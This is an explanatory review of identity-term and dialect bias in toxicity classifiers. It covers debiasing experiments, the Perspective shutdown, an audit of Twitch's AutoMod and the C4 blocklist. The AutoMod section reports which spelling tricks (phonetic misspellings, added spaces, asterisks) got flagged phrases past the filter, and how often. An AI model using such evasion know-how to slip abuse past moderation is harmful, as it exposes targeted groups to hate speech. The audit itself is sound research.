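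The newspaper articles contained essentially no hate speech, so a classifier could pass that test by flagging less of everything. The penalty relies on a list of group names, so it doesn't protect any group the developers leave out. It also discourages the classifier from relying on those names without supplying new examples of harmless use. If the training posts contain little evidence of how people talk about Muslims in ordinary life, the classifier has little else to learn from.

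### The end of Perspective

Much of this evidence concerns Perspective, a service that Jigsaw is closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access in February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

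Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems against it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text. The other 18 were critiques.

Perspective's scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a team that used a later version to rescore a well-known set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. HateCheck's figures therefore apply to Perspective as it was in December 2020, not to the version that is closing.

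To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to calculate false positive rates or AUCs for those texts. They won't be able to run new swap tests, which require changing a word and getting a new score from Perspective.

The data behind Perspective will remain in use. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

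## Attempts to remove the association from classifiers

Debiasing means changing the training method or the data so that a classifier relies less on a spurious correlation. By 2020 researchers had several general debiasing methods, which had worked well on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Zhou and colleagues tried some of them on toxicity detection and used the ToxTrig lists to check whether the classifiers still relied too heavily on identity terms, slurs and swear words. Most of the improvements were small, and the largest came with a steep rise in missed abuse. Later methods reduced false positives on identity terms much further but also missed more attacks.

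### Training alongside a list-only model

Learned-mixin, a method that Clark and colleagues published in 2019, trains two models together. One is the full classifier, which processes the whole tweet. The other is a simple model that receives only the number of listed words in the tweet, so it can learn nothing except the association between those words and the toxic label. During training, a formula combines their predictions:

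p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

Here p holds the full classifier's probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", and b holds the list-only model's. The factor g(x) sets how much weight the list-only model gets for tweet x, and softmax rescales the results so they add to 1. After training, the researchers discard the list-only model and use the full classifier.

Suppose a tweet contains a swear word, the list-only model gives it a 90% chance of being toxic, the full classifier gives it 50%, and g(x) is 1. The combined prediction is then 90%. If the tweet is toxic, this is nearly right, so training changes the full classifier little. If the tweet is harmless, the combined prediction is badly wrong, and the full classifier's own prediction has to fall below 10% to bring the combined one below 50%. The full classifier therefore learns most from tweets that the list-only model gets wrong, and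 training does little to make it associate swear words with toxicity.

If training set g(x) to zero, the list-only model would have no effect and the method would fail. To prevent this, the method penalizes weighted predictions from the list-only model that are close to fifty-fifty.

Zhou and colleagues trained one version with swear words (ONI) and another with all three ToxTrig categories. They didn't train separate versions for neutral identity terms (NOI) or for slurs and contested group terms (OI), because list-only models for those words were too inaccurate to be useful.

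### Training on a third of the tweets

The other methods tested, AFLite and DataMaps, don't need a word list. Both select training examples by how easy they are to classify, on the theory that very easy examples often contain a shortcut. If a crude model can classify a tweet correctly because of one swear word, a better model trained on that tweet learns to use the same clue.

AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different portions of the data and tests each on the rest. It discards the examples that most of them get right, then repeats this until the dataset shrinks to a chosen size.

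DataMaps trains the full classifier once and records its confidence in the correct label for each example throughout training. Examples are "easy" if confidence is consistently high, "hard" if it is consistently low, and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates. Researchers can then train a new classifier on only one of these groups.

For each method, Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the Founta training tweets, with the same proportion of toxic tweets as the full set. They used a random third as a control. They trained RoBERTa-large, the larger version of a 2019 language model, three times per method and averaged the results on 12,893 test tweets. All figures in the table are percentages.

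| Training | Accuracy, all tweets | FPR, NOI | FPR, OI | FPR, ONI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 94.2 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 64.7 |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 | 85.7 | 43.7 |
| Learned-mixin, all ToxTrig words | 90.4 | 11.2 | 71.4 | 44.6 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 83.3 | 67.2 |
| AFLite | 93.9 | 11.3 | 85.7 | 68.0 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 94.3 | 7.4 | 85.7 | 64.4 |
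| DataMaps, hard third | 94.5 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 |
| DataMaps, easy third | 94.0 | 5.9 | 83.3 | 60.3 |

Learned-mixin lowered the false positive rate on swearing by about 20 percentage points, far more than any other method. It also lowered accuracy by four to five points and didn't reduce false positives on neutral identity terms. Training on the hard third of the data cut the false positive rate on neutral identity terms from 10.2% to 6.3% with no loss of accuracy, but barely changed the rate on swearing. AFLite did no better than a random third of the data on any of the three false positive rates.

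### What the lower rates cost

The false positive rate covers only harmless tweets, so a classifier can improve it by flagging less of everything. Published F1 scores make it possible to check for this. For a group of tweets,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed)

The test set contains 3,236 tweets with a swear word. By the reconstruction used earlier, 205 are harmless and 3,031 are toxic. The classifier with ordinary training had an F1 of 97.3 on these tweets, which means it wrongly flagged about 133 harmless tweets and missed about 31 toxic ones. The swear-word version of learned-mixin had an F1 of 87.9, which implies 90 wrongly flagged and about 585 missed. It wrongly flagged 43 fewer harmless tweets than ordinary training but missed roughly 550 more toxic ones, or about 13 more missed for each wrong flag avoided.

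The full classifier was trained alongside a list-only model that already accounted for swear words, so it lost accuracy when that model was removed. When Zhou and colleagues put the list-only model back, accuracy returned to 94.2%. On these tweets, the link between swearing and the toxic label was mostly useful information, and the method removed it along with the errors.

For tweets with neutral identity terms, the same calculation gives a better result for training on the hard third, but still no clear gain. Of the 602 tweets with such a term, 293 are harmless and 309 toxic. With ordinary training, the classifier wrongly flags about 30 of the harmless tweets and misses about 33 of the toxic ones. With training on the hard third, it wrongly flags about 18 and misses about 44, so the total number of errors hardly changes.

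Identity terms correlated more strongly with toxicity in the easy third of tweets than in the full data (0.077 against 0.045), yet the classifier trained on that third had the lowest NOI false positive rate of all. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the strength of an association in the data doesn't reliably predict how biased a classifier will be. A simpler explanation for the low rate may be that this classifier was less likely to flag any tweet with an identity term, since it also missed about 59 of the 309 toxic tweets.

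A separate test used attacks without swear words. Dinan and colleagues had published 3,000 sentences written by people, 300 of them toxic, including "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Learned-mixin detected such attacks better than ordinary training did, but the filtering methods did not. This is some evidence that learned-mixin made the classifier rely more on the rest of the sentence, though Zhou and colleagues found that none of their classifiers detected these attacks well.

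They had less success with the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected by searching for slurs. The easy part of that collection was 99.7% toxic, so it contained almost no harmless tweets to learn from. Learned-mixin raised the NOI false positive rate from 25.0% to 28.6%, a difference of one tweet among the roughly 28 harmless tweets in that group.

### Fourteen harmless tweets

The eight classifiers in the table have only three different OI values between them, probably because very few harmless tweets in the test set contain a slur or contested group term. Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of such tweets, but their results suggest it is 14, the figure used earlier.

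The published rates are consistent with a set of 14 harmless tweets. Two of the values, 85.71% and 71.43%, are six sevenths and five sevenths, and each was identical across three runs, so the number of harmless tweets should be a multiple of 7. Odd multiples don't work because the remaining value, 83.33%, would require a fractional number of errors. With 7 tweets, for example, 17.5 of the 21 decisions across three runs would have to be wrong. With 14 tweets, 35 errors in 42 decisions give 83.33%. If the runs wrongly flagged 12, 12 and 11 tweets, the standard deviation is 3.4 percentage points, which matches the published figure.

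A count of 28 harmless tweets would also fit these rates, but not the F1 scores. If 28 of the 553 OI tweets were harmless and a classifier wrongly flagged 24 of them, its F1 would be at most 97.8 even if it caught every toxic tweet, but the published score for ordinary training is 98.8. With 14 harmless tweets, the maximum is 98.9, which AFLite reaches.

The 85.7% rate is probably 12 tweets out of 14, and learned-mixin's 71.4% is probably 10 out of 14, so the apparent improvement is two tweets. Even the 85.7% is uncertain, since 12 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The experiment shows that classifiers usually flag harmless tweets containing these words, but it is too small to show whether any method helps.

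### Mistakes in the labels

Zhou and colleagues also read test tweets and found many that seemed mislabeled. They give three examples. The annotators labeled one, which includes "I even piss myself off", as toxic, apparently because of the verb. Another tells a white user to stay out of Black people's mentions, and the third urges people to attack fundamentalists of all faiths. The annotators labeled those two harmless, perhaps because white people and fundamentalists aren't the usual targets of abuse.

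The classifier trained on the easy third agreed with all three labels, and a classifier that corrected them would lose accuracy on the test. Small differences in the results are therefore hard to interpret, because a method that removes the annotators' shortcuts looks worse when the test labels contain the same shortcuts. This is also a reason to correct the labels before training, which Zhou and colleagues later tried with a related problem.

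### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that its features correlated with toxic labels in widely used datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the labels. Garg and colleagues warn that telling annotators the dialect could instead activate their prejudices.

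Word lists explain some of this bias, since annotators often treat words such as "n\*gga" and "b\*tch" as abuse even when friends use them with each other. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. When they compared only tweets containing one of those words, the gap was smaller but remained. Other vocabulary or the grammar of the dialect may also raise scores.

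The bias persists in toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the model's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios compare average scores, so they don't show how many harmless posts a website would remove.

Zhou and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million tweets and their locations. They measured how often each classifier flagged harmless tweets in African American English. For a second test, they used 12,000 tweets from people who stated their race in a survey. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so comparing Black and white authors meant assuming that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

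| Training | FPR, African American English | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Learned-mixin, dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| DataMaps, hard third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| DataMaps, easy third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Relabeled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last row comes from an experiment with corrected labels. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet and its translation into white-aligned English deserve the same label. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations and had it translate the training tweets written in African American English. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of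 8,260 labels, or 12%, and trained RoBERTa-large on the relabeled data.

Relabeling the data reduced false positives on African American English from 16.8% to 12.7%, the lowest rate of any method, while F1 on all tweets fell from 92.3 to 91.6. The gap between Black and white authors also narrowed, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that relabeling the data is more effective than debiasing a classifier. On the paper's own test tweets, however, relabeling beat training on the hard third by only one point. The survey tweets provide stronger evidence for relabeling, because training on the hard third left the gap there almost unchanged at 5.3 points.

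Three of the researchers checked 50 of the 954 label changes and agreed with 84% of them on average, which suggests that about 150 of the total were doubtful. The classifiers that judged the translations had themselves been trained on the biased labels. Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English and the model may add toxic language to its translations. They recommend human translations, and annotators who speak the dialect or have expertise in it.

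Garg and colleagues object to the method's assumption that a tweet and its translation should always get the same label. A word can be acceptable from a Black speaker and unacceptable from someone else, and the translations sometimes removed such a word, as when "that n\*gga" became "that guy".

This experiment doesn't show that relabeling would solve the problem with identity terms. Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that the reasoning behind translation doesn't apply to these terms, because replacing a minority group's name with a majority group's changes what the sentence means. "Keep gay people out of our schools" and "Keep straight people out of our schools" make different demands, so they need not have the same label. Zhou and colleagues also don't report false positive rates for the three ToxTrig categories after relabeling. People could still correct the labels of tweets with identity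 terms by hand, but this experiment didn't test that.

Other attempts to remove dialect bias have been unreliable. On the Davidson tweets, Zhou and colleagues found that learned-mixin lowered the false positive rate for African American English from 25% to 23%. Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment and saw the rate rise from about 1% to 31%, which they attribute to the small dataset and its other biases. Iftimie and Zinn tried adversarial training on the Founta tweets in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, written in 2020). In this method, a second model learns to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the tweet, and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail.

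The second model lost most of its ability to identify the dialect, but the difference in false positives hardly changed. The gap narrowed only when Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels in training. They report that it narrowed partly because the classifier made more false positives on white-aligned English, which would look like progress to anyone measuring only the gap.

### When the bias moves to other words

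A developer might remove the words that cause the problem from the training data. In 2019 Badjatiya and colleagues replaced suspect words with more general ones from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In one version, "Muslim", "woman" and "child" all become "being", while "feminist" and "comedian" become "someone". The original words no longer appear in the training data, so the classifier can't learn to associate them with abuse.

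Garg and colleagues suspected that a classifier trained on text with the replacement words would associate those words with abuse instead, and trained one to find out. On a bias score where 0 is ideal, the score for the original words fell from 0.027 to 0, but the score for the replacements rose from 0.002 to 0.016, which Garg and colleagues call bias shift. Badjatiya and colleagues had reported the score only for the original words, which made the repair look complete. Garg and colleagues tested one dataset and one kind of replacement, and describe their test as a proof of concept.

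Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, where they deleted every ToxTrig word from the Founta tweets used for training and testing. Their classifier was RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model. Its false positive rate rose from 8.4% to 18.3% on tweets that had contained a neutral identity term. On tweets that had contained a swear word, it fell only from 63.4% to 61.7%, even though the listed word was gone.

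Chuang and colleagues think that words missing from ToxTrig carried the bias instead, since no list can include them all. Deleting the listed words also removes information that could show a tweet to be harmless. "I'm a proud gay man" is still clearly harmless without "gay", but many other sentences become hard to understand without the group's name. Either way, the classifier's errors didn't depend only on the words in ToxTrig.

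Hiding the words only during training lowered the NOI false positive rate from 8.4% to 5.3% in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used the same model and tweets. RoBERTa had already learned the hidden words from its earlier training on general text, so it can still interpret them in the test tweets.

### Keeping the useful part of the signal

Chuang and colleagues proposed InvRat, a method that chooses which words the classifier may use. Two classifiers predict the label from those words, and one of them also receives the tweet's ToxTrig category. If the category improves predictions, the chosen words must relate to toxicity differently in different categories, as a word with a spurious link would. Training penalizes such choices, so the system learns to favor words that are equally informative in every category.

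InvRat lowered the NOI false positive rate from 8.4% to 3.4%. Part of that drop may come from how Chuang and colleagues chose the final version. Among versions with nearly the best F1 on development data, they took the one with the fewest false positives, a step they describe only for InvRat.

Lu and colleagues argue that such methods discard too much useful information. In the Founta data, 97% of the tweets containing "n\*gga" have a toxic label, so the word is evidence of toxicity, though not proof. Their method tries to keep the influence a listed word has through its role in the sentence, while removing its tendency to raise the score regardless of the sentence.

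To do this, they train a network with three parts. One part scores the whole tweet, another scores only the listed words in it, and the third scores the two in combination. When the system classifies a new tweet, it makes two calculations and takes the difference:

Debiased score = score from all three parts − score with only the listed words active

The second calculation replaces the outputs of the two parts that use the sentence with fixed values, so its result shows the effect the listed words would have on their own. Subtracting that result leaves the influence of the sentence and of the words in context. For a tweet that advises people not to pay for someone's "bullshit", the model predicted "toxic" with ordinary training and "harmless" with the new method, which matches the label.

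With RoBERTa-large, the method cut the NOI false positive rate from 10.2% to 3.8% and the ONI rate from 64.7% to 58.5%, while accuracy stayed at 94.2%. However, F1 on the tweets with neutral identity terms fell from 89.8 to 86.7. Lu and colleagues report a reduction in bias without a loss in detection, which is true for the test set as a whole but not for these tweets. The table below converts the published rates and F1 scores for the tweets with neutral identity terms into approximate counts.

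| Model and training | Harmless tweets flagged, of 293 | Toxic tweets missed, of 309 |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 30 | 33 |
| RoBERTa-large, DataMaps hard third | 18 | 44 |
| RoBERTa-large, causal method of Lu and colleagues | 11 | 64 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 25 | 35 |
| RoBERTa-base, ToxTrig words deleted | 54 | 35 |
| RoBERTa-base, InvRat | 10 | 71 |
| RoBERTa-base, causal method of Lu and colleagues | 8 | 70 |

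Both new methods cut false positives by more than half but roughly double the number of toxic tweets missed. With RoBERTa-large, the causal method wrongly flags 19 fewer harmless tweets but misses 31 more toxic ones. Tweets with neutral identity terms make up less than 5% of the test set, so these losses hardly affect overall accuracy. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some of the missed tweets may be harmless ones that annotators mislabeled, but nobody has relabeled them to check.

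A site may prefer fewer false positives even if it misses more attacks, especially if harmless posts far outnumber attacks. But it could get the same trade-off by raising the threshold for flagging tweets that contain an identity term. None of the three papers compares its method with this far simpler change, so their results don't show that the classifiers have become better at telling hostile tweets from harmless ones.

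Results also vary between laboratories. Lu and colleagues reran learned-mixin with all the ToxTrig words and got an NOI false positive rate of 6.9%, compared with 11.2% in the original study. Learned-mixin's failure to help with identity terms in 2021 may therefore be due to that particular training setup.

Lu and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the sentences from Dinan and colleagues. Accuracy rose only from 92.2% to 92.3%, and a program that called every sentence harmless would score 90%. They report a bigger gain in weighted F1, from 82.2 to 86.4. But a classifier with 92% accuracy on this test would have a weighted F1 of nearly 90 or more, so those scores must measure something else. In their example of a remaining failure, the system judged "He should go back to his lad" harmless because it contains no insulting word.

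### Civil Comments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses the Civil Comments collection and reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Comments are grouped by identity and label, so harmless comments about Muslims are one group and toxic comments about Muslims are another. If a classifier improves on harmless comments by missing more attacks, its false positive rate improves but its worst-group accuracy can fall.

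Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared six debiasing methods with ordinary training on 16 such groups in *UNMASK*. With ordinary training, BERT had an average accuracy of 92.6% but only 59.0% in the worst group. RoBERTa is stronger on many tasks, but its worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.7%, so better general knowledge of language doesn't by itself break the link between identity and toxicity.

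The best of the six methods, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer of the trained classifier, using data with equal-sized groups. It raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models, and BERT's average accuracy fell by less than two points. This suggests that the classifier had already learned most of what it needed to tell the groups' toxic and harmless comments apart, but its last layer gave the identity terms too much weight.

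Balancing the groups normally requires labels for the identities. Ravuru and Srivastava avoided this by having a language model propose surface patterns from unlabeled comments, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label, then rewrote comments to remove a pattern and checked whether the classifier's score changed. Six of the ten patterns they kept contained identity terms. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults, so a repair based on it would not have addressed the identity problem.

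Finding the right words didn't always help. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried product of experts, which, like the closely related learned-mixin, trains the classifier alongside a model limited to the suspect features. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% when those features were their own patterns and 69.3% when they were insults. With their patterns, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. As in the Founta tweets, false positives fell but missed attacks rose.

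*Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that its method raised worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments to 79.5%, from 57.1% with ordinary training. The method automatically finds underrepresented groups and trains the classifier on a balanced sample of them. But average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%, so a site using it would make many more mistakes on ordinary comments to protect the worst-treated group.

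In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) examined how the training method affects a model's scores. Surana trained a small language model on 160,000 comments in three ways: ordinary training, training that gave more weight to comments from small groups, and Group DRO, which kept shifting weight towards whichever group had the largest errors.

Both alternatives ranked harmless comments about minorities lower relative to toxic comments about other things. The BPSN AUC, which measures this ranking, rose for gay and lesbian people from 0.80 to 0.92 with the fixed weights and to 0.90 with Group DRO. Toxic comments about the groups also ranked lower, wherever there were enough of them to measure. The subgroup AUC, which compares harmless and toxic comments about the same group, didn't change. The methods had lowered the scores of comments about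 a group without making the classifier better at telling which ones were attacks.

Fixed weights and Group DRO also created a few extreme errors. Under ordinary training, no harmless comment about gay and lesbian people scored above 0.99, but 4.3% did with fixed weights and 2.1% did with Group DRO. These percentages probably represent four and two comments out of 94, so they are imprecise, but the same thing happened with comments about Muslims and white people. A site that automatically deletes only the highest-scoring comments would therefore delete some harmless comments that it would have kept under ordinary training.

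Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the excess error on comments about white people by only 0.2 percentage points and increased it on comments about Muslims by 1.9. With ordinary training, leaving the 30% of comments about which the classifier was least certain to human reviewers cut the overall error rate from 5.4% to 0.8%. But comments mentioning white people still had an error rate 11 points above that of comments mentioning no identity, because the classifier was often confident when it misclassified them, and those errors never reached a reviewer.

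Another approach is to write training examples that a classifier cannot label correctly by relying on single words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail model, a language model trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Its training data pair each kind of harmful request with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that only the intent differs. The pairs concern words such as "malware" and "suicide", but developers could build similar pairs for identity terms. For example, "Muslims have no place in this town" could be paired with the complaint about the missing mosque, and a classifier that relied on the word "Muslims" would get one of them wrong. Developers would need such pairs for many groups and styles of writing, since Jigsaw's short added examples did little for longer comments.

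## What word lists remove from live chat and from training text

Researchers tested the debiasing methods above on collections of labeled text, where a wrong flag harms no one. In a working system, a word-list match delays or removes the text. Outside auditors have measured these effects in the chat on Twitch, a live-streaming service, and in the web pages developers use to train language models.

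### Lists and classifiers on Twitch

Twitch viewers chat beside a live video, and moderators often delete abusive messages only after others have read them. Twitch gave this as its reason for introducing AutoMod in *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016). AutoMod holds a suspicious message before it appears and tells the sender that it will be reviewed. A moderator then accepts or rejects it.

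AutoMod uses machine learning, and the streamer sets its strictness. According to Twitch's developer documentation, each of eight categories has a level from 0 (off) to 4. Four categories concern identity: disability, misogyny, "sexuality, sex or gender" and "race, ethnicity or religion". The preset for level 3 sets all four to 3 but leaves the separate swearing category off. Like ToxTrig, the settings separate ordinary profanity from language about groups.

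Streamers can add a word list to the classifier. Petrocelli (2017) announced lists of blocked and permitted terms, and AutoMod instantly blocks any message containing a blocked term. The current matching rules ignore capitalization and word order. If a streamer blocks the phrase "hate Muslims", AutoMod also blocks "Why do people hate Muslims?" and "Muslims hate this song too", which contain both words. An asterisk covers variations of a word, so "shoot*" blocks "shooting", even in a chat about shooting stars.

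### What the 2025 audit found

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod on streams that no other users could see. One automated account sent messages, another recorded what a viewer would see, and a third recorded what AutoMod held and why. In December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. For the main test, they set all four identity filters to the maximum.

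| Source of messages | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (sentences written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets that imply hatred) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a flag didn't help tell them apart. Over all four datasets, it was about 1.4 times as likely to flag a hateful message as a harmless one, close to the likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a neutral identity term in the Founta tweets. But DynaHate's writers were trying to defeat classifiers, and ordinary chat is probably easier to classify. The 9% for SBIC may also be too high. A post counted as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive, so the "harmless" posts include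 some that most annotators objected to.

Using a language model to check for profanity, Shukla and colleagues found none in 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, but found some in 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that it flagged. AutoMod is a classifier, but a list of slurs and swear words would produce the same kinds of errors.

Some messages reached neither of the recording accounts. Most of them contained particular slurs, above all the n-word, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a blocklist covering the whole service stops such messages before AutoMod processes them. This hidden filter accounted for 55% of what Twitch caught in attacks on sexuality or gender, 22% in attacks on race, ethnicity or religion, 6% for disability and 1.5% for misogyny. (The paper describes these figures as shares of all the examples. But several are larger than the share caught by any means,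 so they are presumably shares of the messages caught.)

A short list of slurs also protects groups unevenly. With the race and religion filter switched off, the hidden blocklist accounted for 37% of the hate speech caught against Black people, but only 9% of that caught against Muslims and 6% of that caught against Jews. Shukla and colleagues attribute the difference to the n-word, which Twitch has good reason to block and which appeared in the blocked messages far more often than any other slur.

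To test how much AutoMod depends on slurs, the team took 110 offensive posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed. They replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group, and Twitch then stopped all 110. This shows that the original posts passed because of their vocabulary, even though they already made insulting claims. Stopping the new versions wasn't necessarily wrong, since they are more abusive and Twitch bans hateful slurs.

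AutoMod also didn't appear to use the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the team sent them alone, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. The messages were unrelated, however, so the test didn't cover replies that change each other's meaning.

### Harmless messages with sensitive words

Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise banned words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write educational, empowering or neutral sentences around them. Twitch's AutoMod filter flagged 89.5% of these sentences at level 2, "Some Filtering", and 98.5% at the maximum level. The flagged sentences included "All LGBTQ people should live freely", while AutoMod allowed a message proposing a separate class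 for trans students so that they would "not gross me out".

The 89.5% comes from sentences containing phrases the team chose by hand because they were sensitive, so it is not AutoMod's false positive rate for harmless chat, or even for harmless chat about minorities. Some of the sentences also contained words such as "bitches", which a streamer might reasonably want to review. On ToxiGen, AutoMod flagged only 2% of harmless statements about minorities, but the true rate is probably higher because the team kept only statements that another classifier had rated clearly harmless. These results suggest that AutoMod usually allows a plain mention of a group but flags certain phrases almost regardless of context.

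Stricter settings barely helped AutoMod catch implied hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 6.3% of hateful messages at level 2 and 6.4% at level 4. The same change raised the share of the educational and empowering sentences that it wrongly flagged by nine percentage points.

Small changes in spelling got most phrases past AutoMod. Researchers took 50 phrases that it always flagged and altered them in six ways. AutoMod then flagged 42% of the phrases with a phonetic misspelling, 22% with an added space and 4% with asterisks in place of letters. It handled very common slurs better, and caught every version of the n-word except the one spelled backwards. Abusive users can quickly learn to disguise their messages this way, which people writing supportive messages have no reason to do.

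The harm from a wrong flag depends on where it happens. A moderator can release a message that AutoMod has held. But in a fast chat, a reply two minutes late may be useless, and a small channel may have nobody to review it. Moderators can't review messages caught by the hidden blocklist, because those messages never reach the channel.

### The C4 rule

No one reviews the pages removed from training text either. The best documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 copy of the web and used to train the language model T5. They dropped every page that contained any word on the Shutterstock list, which the company had compiled to clean up search suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

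In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this rule. It has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words or punctuation marks) without the rule, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The rule removed less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430.

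Long pages are at a disadvantage because a single match is enough. Suppose listed words turn up at random, once in every 10,000 words. A page of n words then survives with probability

P(no listed word) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

If a filter removes any document that contains a listed word, and such words occur at random about once in every 10,000 words, it will keep 96% of 400-word pages, 67% of 4,000-word pages and only 2% of short novels of 40,000 words. These percentages are only illustrative, because real words cluster by topic, but a rule that ignores length will tend to remove books, court judgments and long interviews.

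Dodge and colleagues had a program sort 100,000 of the pages the rule removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, so most of what the rule removed was not pornography. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been harmful, because the sorting was coarse and a cluster about politics can contain racist pages.

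They also measured which identity terms were most closely associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed))]

A PMI of 0 means that pages with the term are removed at the average rate, and a higher value means more often. Among the terms covered by 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" had the highest values. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the subject of sex probably explains part of the pattern. Punctuation may also contribute, because a program that treats a hyphen as the end of a word finds the entry "sex" in "same-sex marriage", and several of the removed pages were about same-sex relationships.

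Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Even if they read 50 pages for each word, the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". So most of the removed pages with these words were ones the rule was meant to remove. The sample doesn't show what share of all harmless pages about gay people was removed, which matters more for what a model can learn.

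The losses also varied by dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the rule removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. They identified dialects with the same statistical model that Zhou and colleagues later used on tweets. Because the model was built from tweets, it may misread web pages, and it may treat some of the listed words as signs of a dialect. African American English was also scarce before the blocklist was applied. It made up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, based on the removal rates, would have made up only about 0.11% without the rule.

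Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build such datasets.

### What developers do now

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data. Some developers had replaced word lists with toxicity classifiers, as in Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models. Others blocked whole websites by address, or trained a "quality" classifier to keep pages resembling Wikipedia or another trusted source. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but kept it, and used the detection results later. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the reports described no filtering of harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering harmful text and now rely more on training the model afterwards.

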